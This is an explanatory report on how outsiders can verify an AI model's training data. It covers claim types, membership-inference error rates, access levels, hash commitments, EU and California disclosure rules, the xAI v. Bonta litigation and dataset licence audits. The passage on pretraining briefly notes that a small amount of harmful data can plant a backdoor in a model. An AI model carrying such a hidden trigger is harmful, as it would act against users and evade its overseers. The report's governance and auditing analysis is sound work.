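# Verifying What Data an AI Model Was Trained On

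## What a verifier has to establish about training data

In training-data verification, an outsider checks a claim about which data went into an AI model. The company that trained the model is the developer, which technical papers call the prover. The outsider is the verifier, whether a court, a regulator, an auditor, a data owner or a foreign government. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT gets its abilities from its training data. Training software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until they predict a very large collection of text or images well. Copyright suits, licences, disclosure rules and disputes between states now depend on what these collections contain, yet most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

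Between late August and early October 2026, three kinds of verifier in effect asked developers whether they had trained on particular data. On 29 August the European Commission's AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 8 September US officials accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026). On 8 October USA Today Co. and its affiliated newspapers sued OpenAI in New York, alleging that more than 160,000 entries from their websites appear in WebText, the dataset OpenAI built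 to train its early model GPT-2, according to Legal 500's *AI Training Data, Copyright Risk And Commercial Liability* (2026).

These demands differ more than the wording of the question suggests. The newspapers want to know whether particular articles were used for training, and they say nobody had the right to use them. The AI Office wants an account of all the training data. An innocent company could rebut the US accusation only by showing that certain data is absent from its training set. China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, as AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports.

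### How data gets into a model

Data can enter unseen at each of the several stages of training. During collection, developers crawl the web, license archives, buy from vendors, hire people to write examples and generate text with other models. Even an honest developer can lose track of what it has collected. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, supervised leading developers for two years and found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training sets held personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

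Filtering prepares the raw collection for training. Software strips formatting, removes duplicates and poor text, and splits the rest into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) divides the life of a model into six stages and identifies this kind of processing as one that current systems cannot fully verify. Verification is difficult partly because filtering changes the files. The USA Today publishers allege that OpenAI used tools designed to remove author names and titles from their articles, and a search for the original file would miss a copy altered in that way.

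Pretraining uses most of the data. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the software adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to reduce the error. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) that a clean dataset guarantees little, because the developer may have substituted a different one for training. Small additions to the data are harder still to catch. Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol in 2023 for proving which data produced a given model, but it is not robust against small additions, and a small amount of harmful data can be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour.

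Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) adapted a public model to medicine with records drawn from a collection of 112,165 health-care questions and answers. When a company fine-tunes somebody else's model, the original training data also shapes the result, and the company usually has no list of that data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the makers of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen release weights but keep the datasets behind them opaque.

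In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Much of this data does not exist until the run produces it, so developers cannot declare it in advance, and the protocol of Choi and colleagues therefore does not cover it. Other models' outputs can also enter during the later stages. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a 12 February 2026 letter in which OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese developers now combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and reinforcement-style optimisation. Such material is derived data, meaning data made from other data, such as a paraphrase, a summary or a model's answer. It can carry the substance of a protected work without repeating any of its sentences.

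### Four questions inside one

"Did you train on X?" runs together four questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

An inclusion claim is a claim that the developer trained on a particular item. A single good piece of evidence may settle it, such as a log showing that the training run read the file.

An exclusion claim states that the developer left a particular item out of the training data. Evidence for it does not accumulate the way evidence of inclusion does. A verifier who searches ten storage drives without finding the item has learned only that it is not on those ten drives. Reuel and colleagues list verifying exclusion among the field's open problems.

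Does the declared list cover everything? Whatever the developer used in training and left off the list is undeclared data.

And did the developer have permission, whether from a licence, from the consent of the people concerned or from the law itself?

If a list of training data is complete and X is not on it, the developer did not train on X. A verifier who could establish completeness could then establish most exclusion claims with little extra work. Derived data is a partial exception, since a list may name a set of summaries but not the books they summarize. However, completeness is itself a very broad exclusion claim, because it covers everything the list omits.

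Shen and colleagues describe the difference in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the declared data that the developer used, and recall is the share of the data used that the developer declared. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 files and declares 800, of which 760 were used in training. Precision is 760/800, or 95%. Recall is 760/1,000, or 76%, and 240 files are undeclared. A verifier with suitable tests can estimate precision by checking a random sample of the declared files. Recall depends on the whole training set, and the verifier does not know how large that set is or what to look for in it. Shen and colleagues therefore judge recall very difficult to verify unless the verifier already knows which data to test for.

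In practice, a verifier often gets no further than suspicion. *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* (Atkins, 2026) reports a California hearing at which copyright plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge was doubting recall on grounds of general plausibility, since in Atkins's account nobody had produced a tenth issue.

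Low precision is also a problem, though a less obvious one. After the US required food labels to declare sesame, reports of sesame as an ingredient went up, because makers are unlikely to be penalized for over-reporting. A developer could similarly reach 100% recall by listing every source it ever considered, but an author could not tell from that list whether the model was trained on a particular book.

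Permission differs from the other three questions because it is a fact about people and contracts. Suppose two training runs use identical files, code and settings, one with a signed licence and one without. If the computation repeats exactly, both runs produce the same weights, so no inspection of the model can tell them apart. Shen and colleagues make the same point about consent and the pay of data workers. The rules on permission may also be unsettled. In the United States, a developer needs no licence if training on copyrighted text is fair use, and OpenAI and Microsoft asked the New York court to rule on that defence in September 2026. For distillation, permission depends largely on terms of service. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of its models' outputs but forbid using them to build competing models, and it is not clear that copyright covers model outputs at all.

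### What the weights can show, and two ways to be wrong

A model's weights contain no list of its training data. Each batch of data changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, and later batches change them again. A verifier who has a finished model therefore has to infer the training data from the model's behaviour, and may wrongly conclude that particular data was used or that it wasn't.

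A model may have memorised a passage and still not reproduce it. Even deliberate attempts to extract training text verbatim recover only some of it. So a model's failure to recite an article does not show that the developer left it out of the training data. Recitation is better evidence that the article was included, but it is also imperfect. The same passage may appear in several sources, as a wire story does in dozens of newspapers, and the model may have learned it from a licensed copy. Shen and colleagues also cite work in which language models wrote out passages whose n-grams (runs of consecutive words) were missing from the training data, by assembling them from fragments.

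Any test built on such behaviour can lead a verifier to a false accusation, where the developer never used the item, or a missed violation, where the developer did. The false positive rate measures how often a test indicates use when there was none. Even a low rate can produce many false accusations when a verifier tests many items. If a publisher has 100,000 articles, none of them in the training set, a test with a false positive rate of 1% will flag about 1,000 of them.

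Niu and colleagues design their method to limit this danger. They assume the developer did not use a document and flag it only when the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. They also cap, in advance, the expected share of flagged documents that the developer did not use. With a cap of 5%, a list of 200 flagged documents should contain at most about ten wrongly flagged ones on average. The cap does not limit missed violations, and a strict test may flag very few documents.

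Testing whether a model was trained on suspect documents also requires a reference set of similar documents that the developer is known not to have used. Researchers disagree about whether an outsider can get one. Statistical tests of whether an example was in the training data are called membership inference. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a data owner cannot normally show that such a test has a low false positive rate. The owner would have to see how the test behaves on a model trained without the data, but outsiders cannot retrain a large model for this purpose and do not know exactly what its training set contained. The objection is much weaker when a developer or a court can confirm which documents were not used.

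How much of each error to tolerate depends on the consequences of the result. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for generated images and video, where a detector score may be good enough to prioritise a file for review but far too weak for a public accusation. If a plaintiff asks a court to destroy a model, the evidence must carry a very low risk of false accusation. Two governments that have agreed to keep dangerous biological data out of training would worry more about missing a violation, and might accept some false alarms if a closer inspection followed each one.

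### Kinds of access

What a verifier can establish depends heavily on the access the developer gives it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. Black-box access lets an auditor query a model and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the model's inner workings, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as data, code and documentation.

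The terms "black-box" and "white-box" only roughly describe what a verifier can access. Niu and colleagues propose a black-box test that needs the probability the model assigns to each token, which an ordinary chat window does not display. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as typically including the weights, the training procedure and the source code but not the training data. Access to the weights does allow more sensitive tests. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) presents one, GradAudit, that uses gradients, the directions in which training on an example would push the weights. An auditor cannot compute gradients from outputs alone.

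Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of disclosure for the data itself, from a written description to the full dataset. The right-hand column below lists what a verifier still has to take on trust at each level.

| Level | What the verifier receives | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, dataset information | A description: sources, size, processing, presence of personal or copyrighted data | Whether the description is true |
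| 1b, supply chain | How, when and from whom the data came; licences, consent, vendors, contracts | Whether the papers cover all the data |
| 2a, membership access | A yes or no for any document the verifier submits | Whether the answers come from the real training set |
| 2b, subset access | Samples or parts of the data | Everything outside the sample |
| 2c, full access | The entire dataset for one or more parts of development | Whether this is the dataset the developer used |

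The disclosure laws in force in the EU and California mostly require only level 1 access. Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires membership access, the minimum needed to learn whether a particular document is in the dataset. The level of access has to match the question. A contract disclosed at level 1b is evidence about permission but is little help in judging completeness, and a full dataset provided at level 2c may come without any contracts.

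Records of the training run are another kind of access. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), these records can include dataset identifiers and versions, the rules for sampling from the datasets, code, settings, chip types, start and end times, and checksums of the logs. A training transcript also includes the data, in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Regulators can sometimes compel developers to provide part of this. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may demand documentation from the developer of a general-purpose model, and under Article 92 it may evaluate the model itself if the documentation is insufficient, as Mondaq explains.

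Finally, a verifier may have access to the machines. Some chips can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the code they ran and the input they ran it on. Otherwise, access to the hardware tells a verifier more about the amount of computing than about the data, because counting the chips in a building does not show which files they processed.

### Hashes and commitments

Records and datasets are useful only if the developer cannot secretly replace them. The basic safeguard is the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. Under the widely used SHA-256, the hash of "hello" is a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter gives a hash beginning 185f8db3. Changing one letter in a file of a billion words also produces a different hash. Anyone with the file can recompute its hash, and finding two different files with the same SHA-256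 hash would take more computing power than anyone is known to have.

A cryptographic commitment uses a hash, or fingerprint, to fix a statement in advance. The developer publishes a hash of its dataset today and shows the dataset to an auditor next year, and the auditor recomputes the hash and compares. According to Balan and colleagues, this works because a commitment is binding, meaning the developer cannot later present a different dataset as the one it committed to, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the contents until the developer discloses them. A bare hash is weak on hiding, because anyone who guesses the file can hash the guess and check for a match. Developers can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the data before hashing it. They can also hash every file separately and commit to the list of hashes, which lets them show an auditor one file while keeping the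 others private.

Nobody can tell from a hash what a file contains or who owns it. A commitment also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the committed data and nothing else. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* addresses part of this problem by having the developer sign the training record and bind it to the hash of the released model file, so that a user can confirm that the record refers to that exact model. The signature shows who signed the record and that no one has altered it since, but it is just as valid if the developer left out a dataset before signing.

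Hashes are also poor search tools because they match only identical files. A verifier who searches for an article by its hash will almost never make a false accusation, but will miss paraphrases, translations, and any copy with a moved comma, a stripped byline or a different character encoding. Shen and colleagues suspect that this need for exact matches may limit cryptographic methods mainly to items with a fixed form, such as metadata and training timestamps, unless researchers find a better definition of what it means for a text to be "in" a dataset.

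## Public summaries of training data under EU and California law

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) both require developers to publish a written summary of their training data, which is level 1 in the scheme of Shen and colleagues. Neither requires developers to commit to a dataset with a hash. A summary could help a verifier by showing rights holders where to look for their work. It also puts the developer on record, so a later discovery might expose a false statement. Both benefits depend on how much detail the developer has to give.

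### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", using a template from the Commission's AI Office. According to Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. The recital also states that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

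The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 as a six-page Word document. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three sections. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model and says broadly what types of data it used. The second lists data sources, with separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, material crawled or scraped from the web, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The synthetic data part has one field for general-purpose models on the market whose outputs the developer used, and another for models that are not on the market. A developer that distilled a rival's model would have to disclose this or give a false answer. The third section covers processing, including how the developer dealt with legal limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

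The EU duty to publish a summary already applies to models placed on the market since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a company may lawfully have published nothing about a model it released in early 2025. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to fine developers, and to use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 to demand documents and evaluate models. It issued information requests on 29 August 2026. These powers may matter more for verification than the summaries, because they let the Commission ask for the records behind a summary, which the public can't do.

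### Five early summaries, and the missing ones

Blankvoort and colleagues assessed the quality of the summaries by breaking the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. They scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, gave more weight to the important questions, and averaged the results into one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether the intended reader can find and understand it).

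They first searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. By January 2026, a wider search had found four documents labelled as EU summaries, mostly from small or open projects. They also graded a fifth file, which Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, because the file's structure closely resembled the template.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
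|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Only Phi failed. Microsoft answered one question about the use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and the section on user data was missing. However, Microsoft had not labelled the file as an Article 53 summary, so it may not have meant it as one.

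The grades don't measure whether the summaries are accurate, because the evaluators did not compare them with the datasets. If a developer answers "no" when the template asks whether it used synthetic data, the evaluators drop the follow-up fields from the score. This is fair to an honest developer, but a false "no" would not lower the score either. Bria reported training only on licensed data, which requires relatively little disclosure under the template, and scored 100% for transparency in every section on data sources. Nothing suggests that Bria's account is false, but a false account would have received the same grade. The evaluators recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence of reliability, because one of them scored each summary and the other checked the scores.

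Two of the summaries lack information about the base models, which better drafting would not supply. SmolLM is a modified version of an earlier model, and Hugging Face's summary gives no details of that model. Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and Mistral had published no summary of its own. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure what the law requires when the base model has no summary, and did not deduct points from SmolLM for the omission. A reader of such a summary may therefore see only the data used in the latest stage of training.

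Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers, among them OpenAI, Google and xAI, had still not published summaries in March 2026. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other model documentation, but this fell far short of the template. In January, Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. xAI had declined to sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the law requires the summary whether or not a company signs.

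The March search came five months before the Commission could fine anyone, so it doesn't show which large developers have published summaries since. The best evidence for late 2026 is the requests the Commission sent in August to more than 30 companies that had no detailed summary.

### California's twelve categories

AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since 1 January 2022, whether free or paid. Systems used only for security and integrity, for flying aircraft, or for national security and defence by a federal body are exempt. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics that the summary must address:

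1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are enough
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers
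9. any cleaning, processing or other modification, and the reason for it
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Items 5 and 6 concern permission, but a developer that relies on fair use can truthfully report using copyrighted, unlicensed data and still maintain that it broke no law. A developer does not have to confirm that its list of sources is complete, although leaving one out would arguably breach item 1.

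An earlier version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets. Lawmakers changed this to "a high-level summary" after industry groups objected, and nobody has settled how general the summary can be. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, asks whether a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. Another firm, Ervin Cohen & Jessup, says that a single summary covering all the datasets is arguably contrary to the law's purpose, because a bare list of sources need not show who supplied which dataset.

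AB 2013 also sets no penalty and names no enforcer. The likely route is California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under the same law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can win only an injunction or restitution. Shen and colleagues explain that an author would have to show harm from the missing disclosure, and that harm from the training itself might not count. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) found that the attorney general had issued no guidance and started no enforcement as of January 2026. Popular AI reports that the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the requirement.

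OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all posted disclosures. OpenAI's short document lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. Google published one brief statement for services ranging from Ads to Gemini, in which it says its datasets "may include or reference" protected material, which it uses "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". Anthropic's documentation is the most detailed of the three and attempts to cover every required topic. xAI posted what it calls a high-level, limited disclosure as a precaution, according to a footnote in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), in which it asked a judge to block the law.

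### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against it while the case continued.

xAI argues that the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets. Federal and California law both define a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. xAI uses legal data to illustrate the value. Many developers might collect rulings from court websites, while one also uses a less obvious source such as Justia, a free legal site, and gets a better model as a result. If that developer had to name the source, its rivals would copy it. To show that it protects this information,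 xAI cites confidentiality agreements, storage locations known only to staff who need them, and access that expires when a project ends.

The next step in xAI's argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property protected by the amendment. xAI argues that the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so forced publication takes the property outright, and California offers no payment. As a fallback, xAI argues that the law upsets the expectations on which the company invested, because it covers models released as far back as 2022. That argument is stronger for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which came out before the governor signed the bill in September 2024, than for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out afterwards.

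Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March 2026. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract". xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their disclosures without going to court. Sokhansanj had argued in January that if the attorney general treated those disclosures as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show why its disclosure would reveal more.

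xAI's free-speech argument could have much wider effects. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. It says the fit is poor, because consumers care how well a model performs and only competitors can use technical details about datasets. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product. In a July 2026 brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta called them "classic commercial speech", which receives less protection. Bernal provisionally agreed that they were commercial speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must advance a substantial state interest and go no further than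 necessary.

Nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if an appeals court applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013 and found that the law failed, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The company's trade-secret argument and its complaint that the law is too vague to obey probably threaten other transparency laws less.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Judge Danielle Forrest also pressed California's lawyer on the limits of the state's power to demand information.

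The climate decision, issued nine days before the hearing, offers some support to each side. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they use, treating such reports as commercial speech. The court blocked the duties to report supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risk. A training-data summary describes a company's own product, which seems closer to the reports the court allowed. But the duty to name outside sources and owners of data looks a little more like supply-chain reporting, and xAI might argue this. The court had not ruled on the AB 2013 appeal by 28 November, so the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the constitutional questions will still be open after it.

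California's strongest answer to the trade-secret claim is that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish. Requiring less detail makes the law easier to defend, but verifiers also learn less from the summaries. For example, a summary that mentioned "public legal websites" would keep xAI's hypothetical source secret, but the owner of that website could not tell from it whether the site was used. One way to avoid this conflict is to give the sensitive details to a regulator and a redacted version to the public. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, another California AI law, allows developers to redact trade secrets from their public disclosures.

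### Leads, liability and the three gaps

Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether an image model was trained on her drawings. If the developer names a public dataset as a source, she can search it. If the developer also reports that it stopped collecting data in June 2023, a drawing she first published in 2024 is probably not in the training data, provided the report is true and covers every dataset. Vaguer disclosures help less. OpenAI's start date of around 2018 rules out almost no drawings, because a crawl that year could collect drawings posted years earlier and collection is still going on.

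Shen and colleagues call the mismatch between a law's purpose and what it requires developers to publish the "specification gap". A consumer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a truthful description of the data, but someone who wants to know whether her own name or likeness was included needs membership access, which neither law provides. xAI makes much the same complaint when it argues that AB 2013 does little for consumers. Shen and colleagues want either fuller disclosure or better technical tests, while xAI wants no mandate at all.

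Liability can deter a developer from publishing a false statement only if the statement is specific enough to be proven false. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" protected material is consistent with almost any training set, so even a complete inspection of the data would not refute it. A single log file might refute a more specific statement, such as "we did not train on pirated books". Developers also have a reason to be vague, because an admission under AB 2013 could help a plaintiff in a copyright suit, where much more than $2,500 is at stake. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose not to comply.

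They use American food labels to illustrate what they call the enforcement gap. The nutrition label, which advocates of AI transparency often hold up as a model, has a poor record. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers have no federal right to sue, though competitors do. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, a juice company, to sue Coca-Cola over a drink it marketed as pomegranate juice.

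Claims about training data are harder to verify than food labels. An FDA chemist can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C without the manufacturer's help, but nobody can verify a claim about the number of data points by querying a finished model. The agencies that might investigate also have few AI specialists, while the FDA employs many scientists and still cannot check most labels. The EU is clearly ahead of California on enforcement because it has a standard form, a named authority, fines and a power to demand documents. These do not establish whether the AI Office has enough staff to test the answers it receives.

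Even if summaries are accurate and the rules are well enforced, they might change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Disclosure works only if readers understand it, have an alternative to turn to, and are numerous enough for companies to care. If every good news-writing model was trained on copyrighted articles, a consumer who objects has no good alternative. Shen and colleagues therefore suggest writing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. The grading exercise by Blankvoort and colleagues is a small trial of that idea. They contacted the four developers that had published labelled summaries, and only the Apertus team, which had the best grades, had replied when they wrote up the work. It confirmed the problems they had found and said it would take them into account in its next summary.

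In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that more detail of the same kind would produce accountability. He argues that knowing what is in a dataset tells people little about why the developer included it or how they could contest the choice. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use web crawlers to collect pages for training, but the public does not know how these programs choose which pages to collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Developers also write their documentation afterwards, and it presents a series of improvised decisions as an orderly process.

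Orr is probably right about bias and about who gets a say in how datasets are made. His point matters less to an author who wants to know whether her book was used, because she only needs to know what the dataset contains. The reasons behind a dataset are also harder to check than its contents. A verifier with access to the dataset can compare it with the developer's list of sources, but an explanation written afterward may fit the dataset and still not be the reason anyone had at the time.

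## Licence audits and provenance records for datasets

Developers often rely on other people's licence labels when they write a training-data summary. Besides crawling the web, they download ready-made datasets from sites such as Hugging Face, the main public host of AI models and datasets, where a dataset's page may show a licence. If the label is wrong, even an honest developer will repeat the error. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, set out to check these labels against the datasets' original sources.

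### Tracing a licence to its source

The first audit by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), covered 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets. All were for fine-tuning, so the audit left out the much larger web collections that developers use for pretraining.

For each dataset, an annotator first gathered every licence shown on GitHub, Hugging Face, the research catalogue Papers with Code and the collection's own pages. The annotator then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. Next, the annotator identified the type of licence and classified it by whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, and required anything made from the data to carry the same licence (a "share-alike" condition). If a dataset had several licences, the strictest terms counted. Finally, the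 annotator recorded where the text came from and who had made the dataset, because company lawyers also consider these facts when judging risk.

The table compares the labels on three sites with the licences the auditors found. The auditors classified 432 of the datasets as allowing only non-commercial or academic use.

| Site | No licence shown | Label looser than the audited licence | Restricted datasets shown as commercial |
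|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 58 of 432 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 122 of 432 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 7 of 432 |

The auditors failed to find a licence for only 30% of the datasets, so most of the missing labels existed elsewhere. The figures for looser labels include blanks, because Longpre and colleagues treated a blank as looser than a non-commercial licence. Most of GitHub's 29% are therefore omissions. The last column counts only outright contradictions, which often arose because someone had mistaken the code's licence for the data's. The auditors also counted OpenAI's terms of use, which ban building competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Whether those terms bind people who did not generate the outputs themselves is disputed.

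This first audit generally accepted the creators' statements about their licences. A dataset of scraped newspaper articles released under the permissive MIT licence could have passed. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) therefore added the terms of the original sources, and extended the audit to 3,916 datasets, including 95 for speech and 104 for video. Non-commercial licences covered 25% of the text datasets, 33% of the speech datasets and 32% of the video datasets. But 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video, measured in tokens or hours, had a restriction on at least one source. About 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl it even when a video's creator has chosen a permissive licence.

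Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, automated the tracing at LG AI Research. Their AI agent starts at a dataset's web page, finds its licence and the datasets, models and tools that went into it, and then does the same for each of those. The agent scores every item from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) on 14 legal criteria. A dataset's overall score is

R = Σ w_c × min R_c(d)

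where w_c is the weight of criterion c and the minimum runs over the dataset and everything upstream of it. One bad ancestor is enough to pull down the score on a criterion. UltraFeedback, for example, has an MIT licence and looks low-risk alone, but its ancestors include Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4, and this moves it to the riskiest class. Of 2,852 datasets that looked commercially usable from their own licences, 605 still did after tracing. This is a cautious lawyer's estimate of risk, and it does not mean that the other 2,247 infringe anyone's rights.

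More recent audits have followed licences from datasets into models and applications. The MIT and Apache licences grant permission on the condition that copies include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets it checked lacked the full licence text. A July follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Where all three items had a declared licence, permissive terms reached the application in 95.1% of cases, but every type of licence with stronger conditions did so in fewer than 7%.

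A dataset's licence label can be misleading. Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label, although the rights holders had not given permission. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

A lost licence label is not always a breach, since training on the data may be fair use. The July study also covers only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face whose publishers declare their training datasets. For the rest, auditors have no declared datasets to check.

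### One essay on its way to a training batch

An auditor could work much faster if every dataset came with a provenance record, which states where the data came from, how people changed it and on what terms others may use it. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that writes such records for scientific data, compatible with the web standard PROV-O. Each record lists entities (files with their SHA-256 hashes), activities (processing steps with their inputs and outputs) and agents (the people or programs responsible). If the hash of each step's input matches the hash of the previous step's output, an auditor can trace the finished dataset back to its sources. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers also log the collection method, licence restrictions and filtering rules for each part of a pretraining corpus, along with any exceptions that managers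 approved.

Web text rarely has a provenance record. Suppose a beekeeper publishes an essay on her own site and forbids commercial use on a separate terms page. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes the route from a producer like her to model training as a supply chain, with crawling and processing in between.

1. **Crawl.** Common Crawl's program fetches the essay and stores it with its address and the date. The terms are on another page, which the program may not fetch, and nothing in the essay's own entry states them.
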